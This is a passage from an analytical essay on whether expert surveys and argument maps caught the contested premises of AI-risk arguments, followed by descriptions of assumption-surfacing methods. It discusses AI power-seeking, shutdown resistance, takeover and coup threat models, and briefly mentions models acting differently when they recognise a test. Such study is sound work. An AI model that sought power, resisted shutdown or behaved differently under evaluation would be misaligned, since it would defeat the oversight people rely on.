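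A question's wording can also change after people have answered it. The Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The average answer was 23 percent, which the Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it restored the original wording after a reader called titotal objected. The first report treated two different beliefs as the same. An expert who was sure that exactly 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and that most would choose something slower, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose it.

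### Asking what matters most

Questions about priorities can reveal differences that questions about dates and probabilities miss. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports how often experts placed each risk among their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5 percent. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent on average, so even after three rounds of discussion, they chose the leading risk only about twice as often as they would have by chance.

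The same experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continued. These estimates are hard to compare with the AI Impacts results, which sound much less pessimistic, because GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) gives a much lower threshold for catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Carlsmith's argument requires ten times that financial damage before humanity loses power.

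A smaller poll had similar results. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026), 37.9 percent thought the main danger of the next ten years was people misusing AI, and 28.2 percent chose structural harms such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose misalignment. Safety leaders at the 2026 summit had also wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, so they share that concern with other AI researchers. But safety researchers are probably more likely to assume that the greatest danger comes from what AI systems themselves will try to do.

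The poll's findings on when AGI will arrive are also hard to compare with other surveys because the definitions differ. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, on a definition that required AI to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents had given even odds of HLMI by 2042. Some of the difference must come from progress since then, but the definition of HLMI is also much stricter, since it covers every task. More than half of the Cybernews respondents still thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. In Field's survey, most people outside AI safety had also doubted that existing methods would be enough.

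Interviews can reveal divisions that are hard to see in these samples. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees generally expected AI to grow from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but the academics were more skeptical than researchers at the leading companies that explosive growth would follow. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents those companies, because it draws its sample from venues where they have been publishing less. A premise common inside the companies could therefore look like a minority view in its results.

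### When one side writes the questions

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is a good example of what a comparison group can reveal. It asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits, many of them worrying. The only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not was "take actions to attain power". Carlsmith's argument depends on this trait, and it is the one that safety researchers are most used to assuming.

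The survey could find this because its designers already knew that power-seeking was central. They also asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Safety researchers who move straight from "this problem is important" to "people should work on it now" could learn from that result. But here too, safety researchers had already written the premise down.

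Field made more effort to include outsiders' views. He used a language model to find the most common objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 interviews with Vael Gates, and took his nine statements from those. But Gates began by presenting the standard arguments for existential risk, so the researchers were objecting to a case that safety researchers had framed. An AI researcher who thought the important question was who would own the systems had less opportunity to say so.

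Even the arithmetic used to combine people's forecasts of HLMI assumes that it will arrive eventually. Grace and colleagues fit a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, and this curve always approaches 100 percent if it runs for long enough. If a respondent puts the chance of HLMI at 1 percent in ten years, 3 percent in twenty and 5 percent in fifty because they think it is probably impossible, the fitted curve will still approach 100 percent. This makes little difference to an estimate for the next few decades, but the method cannot represent Dietterich's point that HLMI may never be built. AI safety researchers would be unlikely to notice this assumption, as would any machine learning researcher who also thinks that HLMI is a matter of time.

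Comparing the two groups, however many times, may not reveal a premise that both share. To find premises that only safety researchers hold, Mitchell's colleagues at FAccT could swap the roles by writing 15 statements about AI that they consider obvious and asking safety researchers whether they agree. If most of the safety researchers rejected one of the statements, both groups would have a disagreement to explain.

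## Whether surveys and maps caught assumptions that were later challenged

Asking safety researchers to rate other people's statements would show what they believe now. Old surveys and maps can show whether a premise of the argument for AI risk was already on a questionnaire or diagram when critics attacked it, and whether researchers had treated it as agreed or disputed.

Four premises have drawn prominent challenges:

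- The world cannot coordinate to slow AI down.
- Human values are too complex to specify.
- Capable AI systems come to pursue goals coherently and to seek power.
- The central danger is a takeover by misaligned AI.

If a survey showed that people disputed one of these assumptions before the challenge appeared, researchers had fair warning. A map that listed the assumption as agreed was also useful, because it left a dated record that people relied on it. A survey or map that left the assumption out would count as having missed it.

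### Whether the world can slow down

In August 2022 the eight DeepMind researchers split over Yudkowsky's claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Their comments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* are mostly uncertain. One rater thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that Western AI labs could feasibly cooperate and might buy enough time. Another said that extreme things happen in global politics when circumstances are extreme enough. A third mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky because the culture around AI could shift.

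Four months later, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. In her experience, their first answer was "of course not", and then they avoided the topic. She acknowledged that she saw only one corner of a large community. Others had also raised the subject before her. She credited the LessWrong writer lc with observing that it had been close to taboo, and she answered objections that the blogger Scott Alexander had already collected.

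Grace argues that people apply a double standard when they put enormous effort into technical alignment despite its great difficulty, but treat the difficulty of coordination as a reason to give up. She also thinks restraint is more common than they suppose. Her examples of valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons include human cloning, geoengineering and strep A vaccine trials, which American regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s.

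Her most useful argument is about the "arms race" that people cite as the reason nobody can stop. She compares three games in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone also takes the other's ten units. In what she calls the suicide race, both players lose ten units if anyone builds. The third game has a 50 percent chance of ending like the suicide race and otherwise works like the arms race.

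| Your payoff | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

A player's best choice is to build in the arms race and not to build in the suicide race, regardless of what the other player does. In the third game, the best choice is to do the same as the other player.

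Grace stresses that the numbers are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss strengthens her point. With a loss of ten units, matching the other player is best if the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent. With a loss of 1,000 units, it is best between about 0.9 and 90 percent, which covers most of the risk estimates safety researchers give. To justify racing, someone with an estimate in that range must believe that a rival will build AI regardless, which is the premise about coordination, and not just that a rival exists.

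There are serious objections to slowing AI down. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected attempts at regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. Rohin Shah argued that slowing down could make a later takeover easier, partly because computing power would accumulate in the meantime and allow a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Grace used AI Impacts' survey to answer the worry about enemies. She argued that caution would not betray AI researchers, since the median respondent gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. Running the survey also made her doubt that people in Asia could not be reached. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers there, perhaps a hundred had replied, and it had felt much like writing to Americans.

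So the DeepMind exercise caught this premise before Grace's essay appeared, and the team had already put work on cooperation first among its possible research directions. But the raters were judging whether coordination could work, while Grace was mainly criticizing the habit of not thinking about it. Yudkowsky's list had no item on whether the raters had ever seriously considered the option.

The wording may also have caused some of the split. In Yudkowsky's full text, restraint by the most powerful actors delays the deadline for solving alignment but doesn't remove it, unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere. The summary that some raters used said only that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. A rater who thought a five-year pause was possible could reject the summary and still accept the original.

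More than a year after the exercise, its organizer, Victoria Krakovna, wrote that progress on governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for coordination on the pace of AI progress. His call weakens the claim that nobody in the industry will consider slowing down, but it doesn't show that companies and governments can slow down, or that a slowdown would last long enough to satisfy Yudkowsky.

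### Whether values are too complex to specify

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah described the complexity of value, among other premises, as apparently uncontroversial. Four years later, a language model raised doubts about that premise.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) took this as evidence that one part of alignment was easier than researchers at MIRI had suggested.

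He separates three achievements that are easy to confuse:

1. An AI understands what people value. It might still lie about this or keep quiet.
2. People have something they can consult that tells them how good or bad an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Barnett calls finding this the value identification problem.
3. An AI cares about that judgment and acts on it.

Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected the first to be the obstacle, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 achieves the third. On the second, he argues that if people can ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer as sound as a typical person's, they are close to having the function MIRI said would be hard to write down.

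Much of Barnett's evidence comes from MIRI's own explanations. In a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

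Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting something into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values mattered because it made that something larger and easier to get wrong. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might use them but can't be built for other reasons. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said MIRI did not expect AI to lack an understanding of human values, and that Yudkowsky was responding to somebody else's argument.

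Soares recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. He made that prediction after GPT-3, so it fits Barnett's claim that people should have changed their minds sometime between the early writings and 2023. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well so early.

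The best part of the discussion was about how people could use a model that answers moral questions. One skeptic said that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves part of alignment. Another reader replied that a person on the phone would be too slow and would know too little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it. A third thought the relevant comparison was between human values and other goals, because a better model of the world makes all of them easier to point to, so training may be no more likely to produce the right one.

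Barnett therefore accepts that human values are complex but rejects a conclusion people drew from this. He writes that the premise shows only that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can program them in by hand. On his view, the premise does little to show that alignment is hard, so it would fail the test of whether denying it changes the conclusion.

The 2019 diagram could not have shown this, because its commentary recorded that people accepted the complexity of value but not what they thought followed from it. Cottier and Shah could have asked whether alignment would be much easier if an AI could judge outcomes as well as an ordinary person. Answers from 2019 would have settled much of the dispute over what researchers used to believe. Yudkowsky wished for an archive of his old conversations to show that he had always distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers.

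The DeepMind exercise came closer. In item 19 of his list, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to train a system to care about particular things in the world instead of its own inputs and rewards, which is roughly the difficulty he says he always meant. That item was neither among the most accepted nor among the most disputed. One rater agreed that there was no principled method, but added that there were no great examples of failure either. The team disagreed about item 22, the claim that alignment has no simple core, and one rater suggested that "help this agent" might be such a core. So by 2022 these researchers had doubts about how hard it would be to give an AI the right goal, though the premise about complexity had seemed settled three years earlier.

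### Whether capable systems become coherent and seek power

Cottier and Shah put this premise on the diagram as a question, under the name "convergent rationality", and called it a commonly held assumption. Shah had already objected to it in 2018, arguing that coherence arguments don't show that an AI will pursue goals in the world.

Those arguments start from theorems in decision theory. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, it behaves as though it gives every outcome a score and picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. People who worry about AI have often added that an agent that behaves otherwise will accept a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. They conclude that capable AI should lose its inconsistencies and come to act like a single-minded maximizer.

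The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the added step. One of the conditions is completeness, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two options or find them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo, even with $10 added to the Rome trip. It might swap Rome plus $10 for Oslo, then swap Oslo for plain Rome, and so lose $10 for nothing. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up Rome plus $10, it would refuse plain Rome, and so avoid the loss without ever ranking Rome against Oslo.

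A competent AI system might then have gaps in its preferences. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, which would remove one reason for them to resist shutdown.

In a good 2023 reply, John Wentworth and David Lorell compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members can often all do better by striking a bargain in advance, which fills in the gaps. If capable agents strike such bargains with themselves, they may become coherent after all.

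J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, examined the other half of the premise in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random, and found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He did not find the other tendencies Bostrom had listed, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support a prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

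A defender of the premise could answer that keeping options open is much of what people mean by power. If one action leaves three outcomes available and another leaves only one, an agent whose favorite outcome is picked at random from the four will prefer the first action three times out of four. The defender could add that companies train AI to complete long, difficult tasks, where money, access and time usually help, rather than picking its goals at random. Gallow's conclusion still bears on Carlsmith's argument, which relies on instrumental convergence, because it suggests that rationality alone won't make a system with flawed objectives seek power.

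The 2019 diagram accommodates the defender's point about what companies choose to build. A separate question, "Incentive for agentive AGI?", covers whether people will build single-minded agents because such agents are more efficient or easier to think about. A reader convinced by Thornley could therefore reject convergence as a theoretical fact and still expect coherent AI because customers want it. Few of the other exercises separated the mathematical reason for the premise from the commercial one.

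The survey evidence is more confusing. The DeepMind team mostly agreed that corrigibility conflicts with reasoning from consequences, but listed as a crux how strongly AI systems are pulled towards such reasoning. In October 2023, between Thornley's post and Gallow's paper, machine learning researchers told AI Impacts that the best AI systems of 2043 were less likely than not to take actions to attain power. Their answers challenged the assumption that advanced AI systems would seek power, but came without reasons.

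Experience with real systems has raised another challenge. In the comment on cooperation, Krakovna also wrote that the leading language models of the time, which are now several generations old, seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability". A LessWrong writer made a similar point in April 2026, noting that AI agents drop their old instructions when people change them. A reader replied that it was too early to tell and that systems would probably become more coherent as they became smarter. If that is the prediction, good behavior from weaker systems is only limited evidence against it.

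### Whether misaligned takeover is the central danger

Two works from 2025 describe how people could lose control of the future even if no AI seized it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Coups have usually needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI that does their jobs might not refuse. A leader could staff the government and army with systems loyal only to him, a developer could build secret loyalties into AI that others rely on, or one group could get exclusive use of AI that is very good at strategy and hacking.

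*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that requires no malicious actor. Kulveit, who criticized the 2026 summit survey, and his co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. A state that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, and people would lose the bargaining power to object.

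Both works matter for what safety researchers should do. Making AI obey its operators is a defense against rogue AI, but it could make a coup easier. It may also do little about gradual disempowerment if each company and ministry has good reasons to replace its staff with AI. A critic could reply that people with honest, capable AI advisers would notice what was happening and pass laws to prevent it. That would work only if they noticed while they still had the power to pass such laws.

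Neither idea was entirely new. The 2019 diagram includes the hypothesis "Creeping failure?", that small problems could build up to a catastrophe as AI gains influence. According to *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, economic incentives could outweigh the problems at each step, until people relied on a complex system that might suddenly collapse or drift away from their values. This is close to the later argument, but Kulveit and his colleagues explain much more fully why institutions would stop serving people.

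The 2020 survey also included alternatives to a sudden takeover, according to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. In another, called "misuse", somebody intentionally uses AI in a way that causes an existential catastrophe. The survey referred respondents to a 2016 piece by Holden Karnofsky for more about misuse and to a 2018 piece by Allan Dafoe for a scenario about war, so people had challenged the premise of a sudden takeover in print before the survey took place.

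How much the survey caught depends on how closely the scenarios have to match. "Misuse" could include a coup or a terrorist using AI to design a virus, and the answers don't show which one respondents had in mind. Some respondents may have thought that a dictatorship, however bad, was not an existential catastrophe. The designers picked the five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions, so the survey was likely to miss a scenario that few people had written about unless a respondent typed it in under "other".

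The survey did record falling confidence in the original story. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said that since joining the field they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence", the scenario in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that respondents may have lowered it only because they came to expect other catastrophes first. The figure also relies on respondents' memories of their earlier views, since nobody had surveyed them when they joined.

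The results influenced later work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, produced a public overview of catastrophes caused by human decisions about AI. It describes a version of every non-takeover scenario that the survey had raised, including ideas that respondents had typed in under "other". AI Impacts has also drawn up an argument map that includes destructive competition, sped up by AI labor, as a separate scenario. By February 2026, attendees of the summit on existential security wanted more work on people using AI to seize power and slightly less on misaligned takeover.

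### Four premises that somebody had written down

| Premise | Survey or map that listed it | Marked as | Prominent challenge | Earlier challenge | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world can't coordinate to slow AI | DeepMind exercise, August 2022 | Disputed | Grace, December 2022 | lc and others | Argument, with help from a questionnaire |
| Values are too complex to specify | Cottier and Shah's commentary, August 2019 | Agreed | Barnett, 2023 | Others in 2023, whom Barnett mentions | Event (GPT-4), then argument |
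| Capable systems become coherent and seek power | Cottier and Shah's diagram, August 2019 | Disputed, though commonly held | Thornley, 2023, and Gallow, 2024 | Shah, 2018 | Argument |
| Misaligned takeover is the central danger | Cottier and Shah's diagram, August 2019, and the survey of August 2020 | Disputed | Davidson and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Karnofsky, 2016, and Dafoe, 2018 | Argument |

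No premise in the table was missed completely, but the dates make this less impressive. Critics had published objections to the last two premises before the surveys and maps appeared, so the mapmakers were recording disputes that well-read people already knew about. The DeepMind exercise has a better claim to have been early, by about four months. The second premise is the only one that a map listed as agreed before a prominent challenge, and nothing on the map suggested that anyone would later question the premise's importance. None of the four challenges began with someone seeing an agreed premise on a map and deciding to attack it.

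These four premises are also an easy test, because they became famous through argument, and people argue about premises that somebody has stated. The table can't include a premise that everyone in the field still relies on without noticing, so surveys and maps could catch all four and still miss dozens of others.

Hindsight also makes the matches look closer. Anyone who has read about AI-enabled coups will take "misuse" to include them, but a respondent in 2020 may have thought only of terrorists. A strict judge could reasonably count the coup half of the fourth row as a miss.

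A fairer test would set the list of premises in advance, and the DeepMind team's ratings would be a good start. In 2032, somebody who had not seen the ratings could search ten years of papers for serious challenges to each item. If critics had overturned several of the most widely accepted items, the ratings would have identified shared assumptions that deserved more scrutiny at the time. But the test would not cover orthogonality or instrumental convergence, because neither was among the 43 items.

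## Methods designed to draw out unstated assumptions

A questionnaire based on Yudkowsky's list covers only the premises he wrote down. Business planners and military analysts have faced the same problem, and some designed methods to get around it. Their work supports a third position on surveys and maps, that questioning people can expose assumptions they share without noticing, if the method is designed to do so.

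Two of the methods, strategic assumption surfacing and assumption-based planning, help people find premises. Two others, Q methodology and cultural consensus analysis, measure which beliefs a group shares once somebody has written them down. A study of AI safety researchers would need both kinds of method.

### Working backwards from rival plans

Strategic assumption surfacing and testing comes from corporate planning. Mason, in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones, and that existing techniques often did neither. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979) worked towards a systematic procedure for uncovering assumptions, analyzing their effects and challenging them. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff set out the full method in a 1981 book, *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions*.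 It has five steps:

1. An organizer divides people into groups that favor different plans. The members of each group should think alike, and the groups should differ as much as possible.
2. Each group works alone. It lists everyone whose behavior could affect its plan, such as customers and regulators, and asks what it must be assuming about each of them for the plan to make sense.
3. The members rate each assumption twice, once for its importance to the plan and once for how certain they are of it.
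4. The groups present their assumptions to each other and debate them.
5. They try to agree on one set of assumptions, and arrange to gather information on whatever they can't settle. According to University of Cambridge's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, they record the critical issues in a planning book, with what they know about each and what they are doing to find out more. Before choosing a policy, they hold a final debate about which assumptions to use.

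The second step is the most useful here because it lets people infer their assumptions from a plan they already support, instead of having to remember them.

In Mason and Mitroff's best-known case, a drug company was deciding what to charge for an important product that faced cheaper generic competition. One group of managers wanted to raise the price, another wanted to cut it, and a third wanted to leave it alone. Working backwards from these plans, they found that the choice depended heavily on whether doctors considered price when prescribing. But all three plans were about price, so if every manager had wrongly believed that price was the main thing to change, the debate would have given them little reason to notice.

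The ratings can also direct attention away from shared assumptions. Planners usually concentrate on premises they rate as important and uncertain, because those are the ones worth researching. An unexamined assumption is more likely to be one that everybody rates as important and certain, so a search for unexamined assumptions should start with those premises.

Experiments have compared this kind of debate with other ways of running a meeting. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published one in which groups of business students recommended a strategy for a company. They compared three approaches:

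- In dialectical inquiry, half of the group proposed a plan and listed its assumptions. The other half reversed those assumptions and built a rival plan on them.
- In devil's advocacy, the second half only criticized the first half's plan.
- In the consensus approach, the whole group talked until it agreed.

Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. The consensus groups were more satisfied, though, and more willing to keep working together. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory research found firmer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. These experiments suggest that organized conflict helps people reason about assumptions, but a good assumption isn't necessarily one the group had overlooked.

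### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

The research institute RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which wanted to know how its doctrine might have to change over the next 30 years. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organization's plans. They call it important if its negation would significantly change those plans, which is close to the definition of a critical assumption.

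One way to find a plan's assumptions is to look for statements that reflect a choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because no army would choose otherwise. "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful, because an analyst can ask what would have to be true for that to be the right choice.

The manager at the night-watch company could have used this rule by asking when paying someone to watch the agent would be the right choice. That question would have led her to the missing premise about the watcher's attention, even if Maya and Tom had agreed about everything.

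An analyst who claims that a plan relies on an unstated assumption needs evidence from the plan. Dewar and colleagues look for places where the plan depends on the assumption and for ways it would suffer if the assumption were false. They also check whether the plan covers what to do in that case. If it doesn't, its writers may never have considered the possibility.

For the Army, the team read the documents behind a draft doctrine and interviewed the people who had developed it. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. One implicit assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The team published nine examples from the list and judged in retrospect that, of these, only the implicit ones were arguably important. Nine examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that an organization's official list of assumptions can miss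 the ones that matter most.

The team next tried to find out which assumptions might fail. It used the Delphi method, as did the AI risk study described in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but it wanted a wide range of ideas rather than agreement. Sixteen experts imagined that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to guess what the Army now did. Before guessing, they could each ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. They saw each other's questions and revised their own, and 14 completed all three rounds.

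People ask about things they think may have changed, so the questions showed which assumptions might be vulnerable. For example, someone asked whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions. The team matched this question with the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability.

The planners then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. Dewar and colleagues retell an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive natural gas platform. The plan assumed gas prices would hold up. Shell's planners worried that better relations with the Soviet Union would lead Europe to drop an informal limit on Soviet gas and oil. They identified people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan.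 In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

An AI company could treat its safety plan the same way. A plan to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, for example, assumes that the tests would reveal them. Evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test would be a signpost that this assumption was failing. In the last two steps of assumption-based planning, the company would choose actions to protect the assumption and actions to prepare for its failure.

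RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book of the same name, attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had not expected to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. The assumptions to look for are both vulnerable and, in the book's words, "load-bearing".

The method has several weaknesses. It works best on a mature plan, because a tentative one reveals fewer of the trade-offs its writers have made. AI safety researchers often have an estimate and a research agenda instead. The 1993 team had no systematic way to match possible changes with assumptions. All of its experts worked at RAND, although nearly half were Army officers on assignment there. The team recommended including outsiders when looking for possible changes, but based this advice on experience. It acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning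 method works, and its main evidence was that planners found the method useful.

### Ranking statements against each other

William Stephenson, a British physicist and psychologist, introduced Q methodology in 1935. He looked for people who answered in similar ways, whereas researchers analyzing a survey usually look for questions that people answer in similar ways.

1. The researcher collects what people say about a subject, from interviews and published writing, and reduces it to perhaps 40 statements.
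2. Each participant ranks the statements on a grid, for example from −4 (least agree) to +4 (most agree). The grid has few places at the ends and many in the middle. Participants then explain their most extreme choices.
3. The researcher calculates how similar each pair of rankings is, and uses factor analysis to group people whose rankings are alike.
4. The researcher works out a typical ranking for each group. Some statements distinguish the groups. Others have about the same place in every group's ranking, and the researcher reports these as consensus statements.

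Q methodology has an advantage over searching for cruxes because the researcher reports points of agreement as well as disputes. Researchers have used it to study trust in AI among Estonian civil servants, and their results included a set of consensus statements. They used the participants' own explanations to interpret each group's typical ranking of the statements. Another Q study, of how ready university researchers were for AI, found at least five distinct viewpoints and no consensus. Neither study was about whether AI might take over.

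A consensus statement is not necessarily a shared assumption. Suppose that a Q study of AI safety researchers found two groups and produced these results, which are invented:

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will give clear warning signs before a catastrophe | +4 | −3 |
| Companies will build AGI if they can | +3 | +3 |
| An AI's goals are separate from its abilities | 0 | 0 |
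| AI systems will keep getting more capable | −2 | −2 |

The first statement divides the groups, and the second is a good candidate for a shared assumption. The third is also a consensus statement, but a zero could mean that people were unsure, didn't care, or had never thought about it. The participants' explanations are unlikely to show which, because researchers usually ask only about the statements ranked at the extremes.

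The apparent disagreement in the fourth score may not be real. Participants have to fill the whole grid, so someone who accepts all 40 statements must still put a few of them at −4. Both groups could be certain that AI will keep improving but find the other statements more worth endorsing. A researcher could avoid misreading the score by also asking participants to mark each statement true or false.

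Q studies also tend to be small and rarely use random samples, so they can show that a viewpoint exists but not how common it is.

### Recovering an answer key

Cultural consensus analysis comes from anthropology. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious doesn't know what the local answers are, or which villagers know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among people's answers. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key for a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most.

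The model makes three assumptions. One set of answers applies to everybody, people answer independently of each other, and all the questions are equally difficult. Each person has a "competence" D, the probability that they know the group's answer to a question. Otherwise they guess. On true-or-false questions, the probability that person *i* and person *j* give the same answer is

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ 2

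If two respondents both know the answer to a question, their answers always match, and if either is guessing, their answers match half the time. Doubling the share of matches and subtracting one corrects for guessing and gives DᵢDⱼ, the probability that both know the answer.

Suppose that Maya, Tom and a colleague called Priya each answer 100 true-or-false questions about how AI agents behave.

| Pair | Matching answers | Corrected for guessing |
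|---|---|---|
| Maya and Tom | 74 | 0.48 |
| Maya and Priya | 70 | 0.40 |
| Tom and Priya | 65 | 0.30 |

Multiplying Maya's two corrected figures and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence:

0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 0.64

Her competence is therefore 0.8, so Tom's is 0.6 and Priya's is 0.5. Allowing for lucky guesses, she should give the group's answer 90 percent of the time, Tom 80 percent and Priya 75 percent.

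Suppose Maya answers "true" to a question and the other two answer "false". Her answer favors "true" by 9 to 1. Tom's favors "false" by 4 to 1 and Priya's by 3 to 1, which multiply to 12 to 1. The combined odds are 12 to 9 for "false", a probability of about 57 percent.

With only three people, the equations can fit perfectly even if there is no shared set of answers, but with more people a researcher can test whether there is one. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a 40-question general knowledge test, which produced 820 pairs of students and only 41 unknown competences. Factor analysis separates the table of matches between students into distinct patterns, and each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If everyone is drawing on the same answers, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the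 first pattern. The students' first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, so their results fit a shared set of answers.

Data from a Guatemalan town show why the test is useful. Twenty-four people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and 23 classified the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines. For contagion, the first pattern accounted for 69 percent of the variation and the second for 8 percent. For hot and cold medicines, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative scores on the first pattern. The 23 people did not share a coherent version of hot and cold medicine, although many writers had assumed it was a shared cultural belief in Latin America.

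Someone could make the same mistake about AI safety researchers. A consensus analysis could have tested Cottier and Shah's impression that their four premises were uncontroversial.

The method measures whether people share a belief, not whether it is true. One statement on the students' test was that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. His last name was Douglas, but most of the students answered "true", and the model produced the same answer. The model's other 39 answers were correct, but it could not distinguish this shared mistake from shared knowledge. If nearly all AI safety researchers accepted a false premise, the model would likewise classify it as correct.

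The model would also assign low competence to anyone who often rejected the group's answers. That suits an anthropologist who wants to learn what a community believes, but it would give Ngo's strong critics the least weight in the results. Researchers looking for doubtful premises should read the least "competent" respondents' comments first.

The method has other weaknesses that matter for AI safety. The eigenvalue test applies to a whole set of questions, and Romney and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the result for any single question. Researchers who have discussed a question with each other may not answer it independently. The formal model also handles only categories such as "true" and "false", although an informal version gives similar information with fewer assumptions, according to *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method.

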